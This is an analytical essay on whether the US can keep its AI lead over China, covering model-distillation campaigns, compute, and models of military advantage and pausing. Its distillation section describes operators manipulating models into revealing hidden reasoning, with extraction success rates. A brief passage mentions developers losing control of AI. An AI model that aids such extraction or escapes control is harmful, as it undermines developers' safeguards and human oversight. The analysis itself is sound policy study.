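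A rival can be close to the leader on average but far behind in a skill that matters to a military. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in 2026, it was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure. American and British government testers then gave it 41 tasks in attacking software. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, K3 never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, whereas the best closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

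But a follower may not need the best model. In tests by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to work out how to attack the flaws they repaired. It built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

### Research, hiring, theft and efficiency

Some of what a follower needs is public. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that developers made about 66% of the large general-purpose models of 2023 openly available, up from 44% the year before. Followers can study these models and the papers that describe them, and avoid approaches that failed for others.

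A rival can hire researchers to gain the tacit knowledge that papers leave out, such as how to tell that a training run is going wrong. Researchers take this knowledge to a new employer even when their contracts forbid them to take documents. In 2022, 47% of top AI researchers had done their undergraduate degrees in China.

Stealing a model's parameters could be the fastest way to catch up. A country that steals the drawings of a fighter jet still has to learn to build the engine, but the parameters of an AI model are a finished product that anyone with suitable computers can run. After the parameters of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, other developers quickly built many new models from it. But a thief would not necessarily get the data and methods used to make the model, and so might struggle to make the next one.

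Followers also benefit from falling costs. Training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 but $450,000 in 2022, a fall of almost 70% a year. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget could train an equally good model two years later without stealing anything. The measured gap is only a few months, so Chinese developers must have made up the difference in some other way or spent more on their best models than their overall resources would suggest.

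### DeepSeek's R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that worked through problems step by step before answering. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and cost $6 million to train, compared with roughly $100 million for American competitors, and DeepSeek used less powerful chips than American companies could buy. Raschka estimates that R1 was 130 days behind when it was released.

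Many people took R1 as proof that clever engineering could make up for a shortage of chips. The $6 million figure is weak evidence for this because it leaves out most of the research before the training run. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* accepts that the total cost was probably much higher.

DeepSeek may also have drawn on its competitors' models. In September 2026, three American security agencies said that it had run organised campaigns since at least 2024 to extract material from American models and train R1 with it. If they are right, R1 was partly DeepSeek's own efficient work and partly an imitation, and we can't tell from its price how much was which.

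### How distillation works

Distillation means training an AI model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it acquires some of the stronger model's abilities. A developer sends the stronger model (the "teacher") many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model (the "student") to produce similar ones. The developer does not need the teacher's parameters.

The best training material includes the teacher model's reasoning. A student model trained on a worked solution to a physics problem learns the method as well as the answer. OpenAI therefore hides its models' full reasoning from users.

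Distillation can greatly improve a model, but the developer needs a decent model to begin with. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, the computer scientist Elbaum (2026) illustrates the savings by comparing a 2023 Stanford experiment, which cost $600, with the training of Meta's Llama, which cost $82,000. This makes distillation look cheaper than it is, because the Stanford researchers started with Llama, which already included the $82,000 of training, and trained it further on answers from an OpenAI model.

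### The documented campaigns

The broadest accusations come from a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models since at least late 2024, over millions of requests. The companies allegedly bought subscriptions in bulk and sent requests through resellers who disguised the requests' origin.

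This would not have been expensive, since five billion tokens would cost $100,000 even at $20 per million. Five billion tokens is also a small amount of text compared with the trillions that developers use to train a large model from scratch. The agencies nevertheless call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". So little text could matter that much if a model learns most of its general knowledge from ordinary text and its most valuable skills from a much smaller number of good examples.

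OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026) says that a campaign to extract hidden reasoning from the company's models began in early July. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking into a database or defeating any encryption. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for this.

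OpenAI then improved its defences. *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract the reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, but only 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. An attacker would need about 500 attempts for each success instead of two, which would cost more and be much easier to notice. But attackers may find better methods, and they can still collect the final answers.

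Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's improvement to its own new architecture, not distillation. 佘 points out that the innovations Moonshot names, such as a new way for the model to relate distant parts of a text, could not have come from another model's answers. He also argues that Chinese models do not depend entirely on distillation, because Kimi K3.1 Pro improved after American companies had tightened their defences.

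That is a good argument against total dependence on a competitor's outputs, but a weaker one against substantial help from them. Moonshot could have trained Kimi K3.1 Pro on answers collected before the defences improved, and OpenAI introduced its strongest defences only after the model launched. A company can also train a model with an original architecture partly on a competitor's outputs.

### Elbaum's argument about the Pentagon

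Elbaum argues that distillation threatens the American military because its newest systems rely on commercial AI models. A Chinese company can start distilling a model within days of its public release. The Pentagon needs time to adapt the same model to its data and equipment, so its rival may have a similar model before American forces can use theirs. Keeping the Pentagon's copy on a secret network does not prevent this if the public can use nearly the same model.

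He proposes that Pentagon staff work inside the AI companies and look for important new capabilities before release. The military would then get exclusive use of some models for a time, and the government would pay the companies for lost sales. During that time, the Pentagon would improve the models with recent data from the places where it expects to fight.

Suppose a rival takes three months to match each public model, and the leader releases a new one every five months. The two are then level for two months out of every five. If the military gets each model three months before the public, the rival matches it six months after the military gets it, when the military has already had the next one for a month. Early access therefore fails to keep the military ahead if the Pentagon takes more than a month to start using each model. AI companies might also want a lot of money to delay each public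 release by three months in a market where they release a new model every few months.

Elbaum accepts that it is hard to say how much of China's progress comes from distillation. He infers that it must be a lot, because Chinese companies lack the computing power to discover as much themselves. But other explanations are possible, including efficient engineering and American chips that Chinese companies have smuggled in or use abroad.

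### What a follower cannot easily copy

A rival can copy a model's abilities through distillation, but it still needs computers to run the resulting model. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. New capacity has been doubling every nine months. If both countries' capacity grows at that rate, China has about as much now as the United States had a little over two years ago. China is therefore much further behind in computing power than in model quality.

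The location of chips does not always show who uses them. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in south-east Asian data centres, a practice that export controls do not prevent. American prosecutors have also charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Making enough chips in China looks harder than getting access to American ones. According to one analysis that Anthropic cites, China's Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as America's Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

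A shortage of computing power limits research even if the models are equally good, because each AI agent needs computing power to run. Suppose the leader has 100 units of computing power and the follower has 10. Each must spend 8 units to train an equally good model, and each remaining unit can run 1,000 research agents. Both want to carry out the same research programme, which takes a million agent-days.

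| | Leader | Follower | Follower that halves its training cost by distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 100 units | 10 units | 10 units |
| Spent on training | 8 units | 8 units | 4 units |
| Research agents | 92,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Time to finish the programme | 11 days | 500 days | 167 days |

The follower has a tenth of the leader's computing power but can do only about a fiftieth as much research, because matching the leader's model uses most of that power. Distillation lets the follower run three times as many agents as it otherwise could, but that is still far fewer than the leader runs.

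The example exaggerates the difference if the last 80,000 agents mostly repeat one another's work, or if everyone has to wait for a physical test. A follower that only wants to copy or counter a particular weapon may also need far less research than the leader did. But in a broad search through many possible weapons, the leader's advantage could be much larger than a gap of a few months suggests.

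Data from users is also hard to copy. If millions of people use a model for their work, its developer can see which answers they accept, which they correct and which tasks the model fails to finish. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on such feedback. A company that publishes an open-weight model learns much less from people who run it on their own computers. Chinese companies have many users of their own, though, and the Chinese government is pushing businesses to adopt AI.

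Military data may be even harder to get, because a country at peace cannot collect what Ukraine's drone makers learn from the front, no matter how many chips it has.

### Whether the United States can hold its lead

Anthropic argues in *2028* that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In its view, Chinese developers have the talent to compete but lack the computing power, and have stayed close by evading export controls and distilling American models. If governments stopped both, the gap would widen. It might then keep widening, because a developer with more computing power can run more experiments, find better methods, and use the resulting models to help design the next ones.

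Anthropic has a commercial interest in this policy, since it competes with the Chinese companies the policy would restrict. It is also one of the main sources of the distillation accusations. Epoch AI's data support Anthropic's claim about computing power, but there is much less evidence for the forecast of a 12-to-24-month lead. By Raschka's measure, several of the main open-weight models since 2024 were only two to six months behind when they came out.

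*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that AI leads disappear within months. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on a popular ranking fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China. American companies also attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China. The paper also argues that export controls may backfire by forcing Chinese developers to become more efficient.

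For that last point it cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies, in which those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. This is weak evidence about AI developers, which buy chips instead of making them. Anthropic also makes the reasonable reply that finding more efficient methods itself takes a lot of computing power. A developer with ten times as much computing power can test more ideas and then apply the best ones on a larger scale.

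The gap has not kept closing since early 2025. *How far behind are open models?* found that it was smallest around the release of R1. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025, while its estimate for early 2026 was four months. The figures for 2024 show that a large lead can shrink quickly, but not that it will disappear.

They also describe a period in which Chinese companies could get around the controls fairly easily, so they do not refute Anthropic's forecast. Stricter enforcement would probably widen the gap, but the gap would reach 12 to 24 months only if smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation account for most of China's ability to keep up. Published research, hiring and falling costs would continue to help Chinese developers, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

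OpenAI's new defences may provide some evidence of how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. If other American developers adopt equally good defences and the next Chinese models fall further behind, distillation was probably important. If the gap stays at three or four months, Chinese developers can probably manage without distillation, unless they have found a way past the defences.

Even a short lead can be useful if the leader uses it well. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that about five months later, an open-weight model could also build sophisticated attacks by itself. The researchers work for Anthropic, but the five months did give defenders time to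 repair software before the ability became widely available.

Military uses may take longer. Anthropic writes that a government could deploy a new AI capability within weeks, including for autonomous targeting or controlling drone swarms. Elbaum thinks a rival may have distilled a model before the Pentagon finishes adapting it. Weeks seems plausible for finding software flaws, because the model's output can be used almost at once, but a new model for controlling drones still needs drones, operators and tests.

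## Whether faster science lengthens or shortens the leader's advantage

A follower whose AI is only a few months behind the leader's will also do faster research. Whether the leader gains depends on how much of each side's work is research rather than building, testing and training, which AI speeds up much less.

### A formula for the window of advantage

The window of advantage, W, depends on four other lengths of time:

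W = D + min(C, K) − F

F is the time from the leader's first working design until it fields the weapon. D is the time from that design until the rival learns of the weapon. C is the time the rival then needs to field a copy, K is the time it needs to field a countermeasure, and "min" means the shorter of the two.

D is negative if spies report a project before it has a working design, as Soviet spies did with the atomic bomb. W can be zero if the rival is ready in time, as Britain probably was for Germany's Knickebein beams.

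The numbers in this example are illustrative. The leader needs 18 months of research to get a working design and 6 months to field it, so it fields a new weapon every 24 months. The rival learns of each weapon at its first use, so D equals F and the two cancel out. The rival then needs 12 months to field a countermeasure, 6 for research and 6 for building, and longer to field a copy. W is therefore 12 months, and the leader has an advantage half the time.

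Now suppose AI makes both sides' research ten times faster but doesn't speed up building. The countermeasure takes 0.6 months of research and 6 months of building, so W falls to 6.6 months. But the leader's research takes 1.8 months instead of 18, so the leader fields a new weapon every 7.8 months and has an advantage about 85% of the time. Each advantage is shorter, but the periods without one shrink from 12 months to 1.2.

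The leader gains in this example because research took up 75% of its cycle but only 50% of the rival's response. If research speeds up equally on both sides, the leader has an advantage for a larger share of the time when research makes up a larger fraction of its cycle than of the rival's response, and for a smaller share when it makes up a smaller fraction.

The 85% figure is too favourable to the leader in some ways. To field three times as many new weapons, the leader has to pay for three times as many production lines and retrain its units three times as often. The example also assumes that the rival never fields a breakthrough of its own, and that a countermeasure to one weapon doesn't work against the next, whereas Ukraine's nets work against several generations of drones.

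Short windows are also harder to use. The coalition against Iraq took five months to move its troops into Saudi Arabia. If the leader needs five months to prepare a campaign after fielding each weapon, it can use its advantage for 7 months out of every 24 before the speed-up (29%) and 1.6 out of every 7.8 afterwards (21%). By this measure, faster science leaves the leader slightly worse off.

### The example under other assumptions

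The table shows what a tenfold research speed-up does in six versions of the example.

| Case | Window, before and after (months) | Time between new weapons, before and after (months) | Share of time with an advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides speed up | 12 → 6.6 | 24 → 7.8 | 50% → 85% |
| Only the leader speeds up | 12 → 12 | 24 → 7.8 | 50% → 100% |
| Only the rival speeds up | 12 → 6.6 | 24 → 24 | 50% → 28% |
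| Both speed up, and the rival learns of each weapon six months before its first use | 6 → 0.6 | 24 → 7.8 | 25% → 8% |
| Both speed up, but building is five-sixths of the work on each side | 12 → 10.2 | 24 → 20.4 | 50% → 50% |
| Both speed up, but the weapon is five-sixths building and the countermeasure five-sixths research | 12 → 3 | 24 → 20.4 | 50% → 15% |

If only the leader speeds up, the rival always faces one or two weapons that it can't yet counter. Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines something close to this, but it requires the rival to lack good AI of its own.

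Early warning reverses the result because the leader still needs six months to build the weapon. A rival that learns of the working design at once can use those months to do nearly all the work on its countermeasure. In this example, faster science reduces the share of time the leader is ahead only if the rival learns of each weapon more than four months before its first use.

The last row probably describes many real contests between an expensive weapon and a cheap response. For example, an air force may need years to build a new missile, while the enemy can defeat its guidance with new software for jammers it already owns. The opposite also happens. Developing a new way to attack computers is nearly all research, but the defender may have to replace equipment at thousands of sites.

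### How much AI was speeding up research in 2026

AI has already sped up some research well over tenfold, mostly on problems where a computer can check the answer. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), though a mathematician disputes who deserves credit for the method.

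*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* gives earlier examples from the sciences. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of predictions for the most complex proteins rose from about 14% to 32%. At that rate, researchers would not have reached the accuracy of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold until the 2070s. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations. Another AI project found nearly 400,000 stable new materials, when researchers had been finding about 2,500 a year. (These were mostly predictions. Somebody still has to make a sample of a material and find out whether it is any good as tank armour.)

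The same paper compares the cost of using mathematicians and AI agents to look for ways to break codes. A team of six mathematicians might spend a million dollars to produce one promising idea in a year, while AI agents can generate and test a thousand new algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. The paper describes designing explosive charges and detecting submarines as similar problems, with answers that are cheap to check. That seems right for the early stages, when a simulation can reject bad ideas, but a navy would still want to test a new detector at sea.

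The evidence on AI research itself is more mixed. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared an AI model with 24 recruited experts on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model chose experiments so well that it needed less than half as much computing power as the best expert attempt on each problem. But in October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI was writing most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

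The following month, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing abilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Both statements could be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, AI could be doing a lot of the work while progress continues at its old pace. Kavukcuoglu also has reasons, as the chief of an AI company, to describe its progress as exciting.

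Speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. If writing code takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI cuts that to zero, the researcher works only about 1.7 times as fast. A company gets a tenfold speed-up only if AI eliminates at least 90% of the time the work takes, including time spent deciding what to try and waiting for experiments to finish.

Military production has changed much less. Construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Even modest changes to American nuclear warheads typically take about a decade. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* describes defence planning as relying on the timelines of both weapons programmes and science, and predicts that AI will speed up science more than weapons programmes. A submarine that takes 11 years to build and then serves for decades may face detection methods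 that nobody had thought of when its design began.

The evidence therefore supports the premise that AI speeds up military science, but unevenly. A tenfold speed-up is believable for codes, software flaws and some kinds of design. For a weapon that needs physical tests at every stage, a twofold speed-up may be more realistic. If research in the original example only doubles in speed, the window falls to 9 months and the time between new weapons to 15, so the share of time the leader is ahead rises from 50% to 60%.

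### Kokotajlo's hoarding model

The formula covers one weapon at a time, but a leader could also try to build a general lead in technology by keeping its discoveries secret. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that this could work even if AI improves gradually and many projects compete. He gave at least a 30% chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage in such a world.

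Kokotajlo's model shows why a project can get ahead without innovating faster than everyone else combined, contrary to a common objection. In the model, each project makes discoveries at its own rate and either publishes or hoards them. Each can use everything anyone has published plus whatever it has hoarded itself, so the project that has hoarded the most is ahead.

Suppose there are ten projects. The leader makes 12 discoveries a month and the other nine make 10 each, and everyone publishes half. Each month the leader gains access to 57 new discoveries and each rival to 56. If the leader stops publishing, it still gets 57, but each rival gets only 50. The leader's margin over each rival then grows by seven discoveries a month instead of one, even though the other nine projects together make 90 a month and the leader makes only 12.

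To show what a technological lead could be worth, Kokotajlo estimates that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the whole world of 1910. If technology advances 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a lead that took 30 years to build then would take only 0.3 to 3 years.

He also describes a project whose one-year lead shrinks to six months through spying, sales and leaks. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-age progress, but at the rates of progress he assumes, they would equal 5 to 50 years. Only the upper part of that range reaches the 30 years his argument requires.

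A more serious difficulty is that the Germany of 1939 had aircraft, factories and trained crews as well as better designs. A project that did 30 years' worth of research in one year would have the designs but few of the weapons, factories or trained people needed to use them. Its rivals could respond while it built up the rest.

The hoarding model also requires the leader to keep its advances to itself for years. Kokotajlo expected investors to pay for this, and pointed out that DeepMind was then losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. Since then, the leading companies have sold access to new models every few months, which lets rivals learn from the models' answers. The hoarding model may therefore fit a future government project better than it fits the companies of 2026, although those companies could still hoard their methods and their strongest internal models.

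England tried to hoard the technology of the Industrial Revolution and failed, because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo replies that secrets leak more easily from a whole economy than from an AI project. He also considers whether the rivals could share discoveries with each other while keeping them from the leader, but thinks this would be harder than a trade embargo. He thinks a coalition that succeeded would in effect be a single project with its own advantage.

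### Whether leaks speed up with research

Kokotajlo assumes that leaks and spying will not speed up 10 to 100 times along with research, because people and institutions will still work at human speed. He says he isn't confident in this assumption, and a great deal depends on it.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a model that shows how much. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means knowledge passing to it from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month. If both sides' research moves at a steady speed, the gap settles at this size:

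gap = (leader's speed − speed of the follower's own research) ÷ share of the gap closed by diffusion each month

For example, if each month the leader gains 10 points, the follower's own research gains 2, and diffusion closes 13.3% of the gap, the gap settles at 60 points. The follower is then six months behind.

| | Gap | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Original speeds | 60 points | 6 months |
| Both sides' research ten times faster, diffusion unchanged | 600 points | 6 months |
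| Both sides' research and diffusion ten times faster | 60 points | 0.6 months |

If Kokotajlo is right about leaks, the time lag stays the same but covers ten times as much progress. If leaks speed up too, the gap in progress stays the same and the time lag almost disappears. A finding that China's lag is steady at a few months therefore would not show that the balance of power is steady, because the same lag covers more progress when research is faster.

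Some kinds of diffusion seem limited by how fast people can act. A researcher who changes employer still has to move house, and a company cannot train on a competitor's new model until it gets access to it. A stolen AI model, however, contains everything its developers had trained into it by the day of the theft, so one theft a year could be enough to keep a follower close to the leader.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale whose top level can withstand the best-resourced state attackers. They put AI companies at level two or three and doubt that quick fixes could get them to level four or five within months. They add that AI could supply some of the expertise thieves need. It could also help defenders find security flaws in their own systems, and a project that needs fewer people has fewer who might talk. Kokotajlo's assumption therefore seems reasonable for hiring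 and gossip but doubtful for theft.

### What happens if the leader stops

Gan mainly asks how long the leader could pause AI development before a rival caught up. In his main example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up, because about 81% of its initial progress comes from the leader and this help fades as the gap closes.

The time a follower needs to catch up shrinks during an agreed pause, even if neither side improves its AI, because both keep adding computers. A follower that secretly restarted its research at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. If it restarted after one year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. A follower with as much computing power as the leader and no help from diffusion would need 4.4 months if it restarted at the start of the pause.

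Gan then asks how long a pause between the United States and China could last if both sides must pay for inspections and each could gain by cheating. As the time to catch up shrinks, inspectors have to find a violation sooner, which costs more. In his example, the inspections are worth paying for until month 18.9. If they cost half as much, they are worth paying for until month 31.8, and if they cost twice as much, the agreement never starts.

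These dates depend on values that Gan chose. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo went on to lead, and the 81% figure follows from them. The model is therefore not independent evidence of how much China learns from American companies. But its more general point also applies to weapons, where a leader that watches only the visible gap can miss that its rival now needs much less time to close it.

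### RAND's simulation of economic dominance

A lead in AI could also grow if it made a country richer and the country spent the extra income on more AI. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) simulated this for a leader and a follower. He tracked the gaps between them in AI quality, how widely they use AI, and computing hardware. Each gap can affect the others. Better AI can encourage wider use, which can improve the AI further, and higher income can pay for more hardware.

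Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, giving the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Nobody knows how strong these effects are, so he drew each strength at random from a wide range. He counted a result as extreme if the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. From an equal start, the leader's income would have to grow about 26% a year faster than the follower's to reach that level in 20 years.

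The leader reached that threshold in 2,024 runs, or about half. In roughly a fifth, the follower tended to catch up, and in the rest the gap widened but stayed below the threshold. A longer head start made an extreme gap more likely but hardly changed how often the follower caught up. If investors moved money quickly towards more productive uses, the leader reached the threshold more often, in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 62% with a 24-month one.

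These shares are not reliable as probabilities, because they depend heavily on whether AI progress reinforces itself, and the simulation provides no evidence that it does. The strength of this effect could be anything from −0.30 to 0.50, where a positive number means that a gap in technology feeds its own growth. It was positive in 96% of the runs with the threshold result. If all values in the range are equally likely, about 62% are positive, so roughly 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would have had self-reinforcing progress. The threshold result would then have occurred in almost 80% of those runs, but in only about 5% of the others.

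The upper limit of 0.50 also depends on an assumption about leaks. Sytsma assumed that a quarter of the leader's extra software progress would stay out of the follower's reach. If only a tenth did so, the same calculation would give a limit of about 0.21, and progress would reinforce itself in fewer runs.

He also tested what a follower could do after the leader had become five times as rich. Strong measures to slow the leader's research and hardware supply prevented the extreme result in 93% of cases without self-reinforcing progress, but only 12% of cases with it. Acting earlier usually helped more. A shorter online summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to the threshold of about 10 years with self-reinforcing progress and 14.5 years without it.

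According to the summary, the model tracks income, not military or geopolitical power. A country a hundred times as rich as its rival could buy far more weapons, but wealth has not given the United States as many small drones as Ukraine or let it force North Korea to disarm. The simulation also leaves out alliances and assumes that AI can completely replace human workers, which would make the leader's economy grow faster.

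### Weisiger's reply from the history of war

The political scientist Alex Weisiger doubts that even very good military AI would give its first owner a large advantage. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger 2025) considers better decisions and faster decisions separately.

He argues that better decisions help less than one might expect because a competent enemy avoids being predictable. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come. If French and British generals had recognised the deception sooner, they might have cut off the German army. An AI system could find the best gamble available, but that gamble could still fail. An early military AI system might also have blind spots that an enemy could exploit.

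Weisiger thinks AI could outperform people most in cyberattacks, but he sees no reliable way for it to reach computers disconnected from every network. James Fearon suggested blackmail, but that is hardly reliable.

Fast decisions might let drone swarms overwhelm a local defence. Weisiger replies that each side in Ukraine has looked for a way to limit each of the other's innovations, and that no system survives for long when both sides have so much firepower. An army that relied on AI would have to replace its systems constantly, so it could fight only as fast as its factories could supply them.

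Suppose an army starts with 10,000 excellent drones, loses 5% of them a day and receives 100 new ones a day. After a month it has about 3,700, and the number keeps falling towards 2,000. If a better design halves the loss rate, the number falls towards 4,000. Doubling production of the old design would have the same long-run effect. Better science helps, but a rival with larger factories can make up for worse designs.

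Weisiger's third argument is that nuclear weapons would still protect their owners. This assumes that the weapons will remain easier to hide than to find, and easier to launch than to stop. Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence will change this, so the argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who agrees with him. But Weisiger needs only a small chance that a warhead would get through, since even one could do intolerable harm. A government would have to be extremely confident in a new sensor before risking its largest cities on it.

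He accepts that AI could widen the gap between advanced armies and weak ones. Against an advanced army without the best AI, he expects the gain to be real but smaller, partly because less capable AI will give armies much of the benefit of fast decisions. He also expects AI to strengthen well-supplied defences, making it harder for any leader to conquer territory. Military victory would not guarantee the political outcome the leader wanted either, since the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq for reasons other than a lack of military power.

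His argument is strongest against the claim that one invention will let a state dominate another great power, and weaker when the leader keeps bringing out new weapons. If the leader fields one every 7.8 months, the rival has to keep finding countermeasures at that pace, and a single failure could do serious harm. To prevent a lasting lead, the rival must find countermeasures reliably as well as quickly, and the war in Ukraine shows only that they are often found quickly.

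### The case against racing

If a small lead in AI gives only a small or brief advantage, a state has less reason to take risks to be first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this case, though for much of their argument they grant that the winner of a race could dominate everyone else.

In the usual argument for racing, two states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. If neither races, each gets 3 points. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. If both race, each gets 2.

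The paper then reduces the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. Developers might lose control of their AI, or a state that feared defeat might start a war to prevent it. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study and use each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

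With those payoffs, racing is still each side's better choice, because it yields 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. Doubts about whether the winner could dominate may matter more. If they cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2.5, a state that expected its rival to hold back would do better to hold back too. Each state would then need some assurance that the other would hold back, but neither would gain by racing if the other did. The paper leaves open whether a state should race if it knows that its rival will.

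One of their reasons for doubt is that the leader may gain less and less from each addition of computing power and data. Pushing the frontier forward would then be harder than catching up, especially for a follower that can learn from the leader's models. They accept that this argument could fail if AI keeps finding more efficient ways to train its successors.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts with a bleaker result. In its simplest model, the United States and China would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but they end up sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons" or the possibility of a first strike makes the rivalry less stable, though cooperation could become possible if the model includes risks that threaten both countries.

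### Preparing countermeasures instead of winning the race

A state can also prepare for a rival to make a breakthrough first. Frelinger and Mueller call their version of this the AGI Rideout strategy, which is inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It recommends investing in resilience and countermeasures to help the United States avoid disaster however AI develops, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down.

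A state that prepares in this way tries to reduce K, the time it needs to field a countermeasure, before it knows what the weapon will be. It can't research the specific countermeasure in advance, but it can have spare factories, trained crews, dispersed bases and equipment that accepts new software.

The example suggests that once research is fast, the rival gains more from building faster than from speeding up research further. After the tenfold speed-up, the rival's countermeasure takes 0.6 months to research and 6 months to build. If the rival doubles its research speed, the window falls only to 6.3 months, and the leader is ahead about 81% of the time. If it instead halves its building time, the window falls to 3.6 months, and the leader is ahead only 46% of the time.

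*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* suggests preparing more ways to retaliate as well as to defend. The United States has developed weapons that it chose not to deploy, and some of them do not share the weaknesses of its present nuclear forces. Keeping a variety of these ready would prevent a rival with one breakthrough from disabling them all. The paper acknowledges that this could set off a destabilising arms race. Spare factories and dispersed bases seem less likely to do so, though a rival could not be sure that the factories would make only defences.
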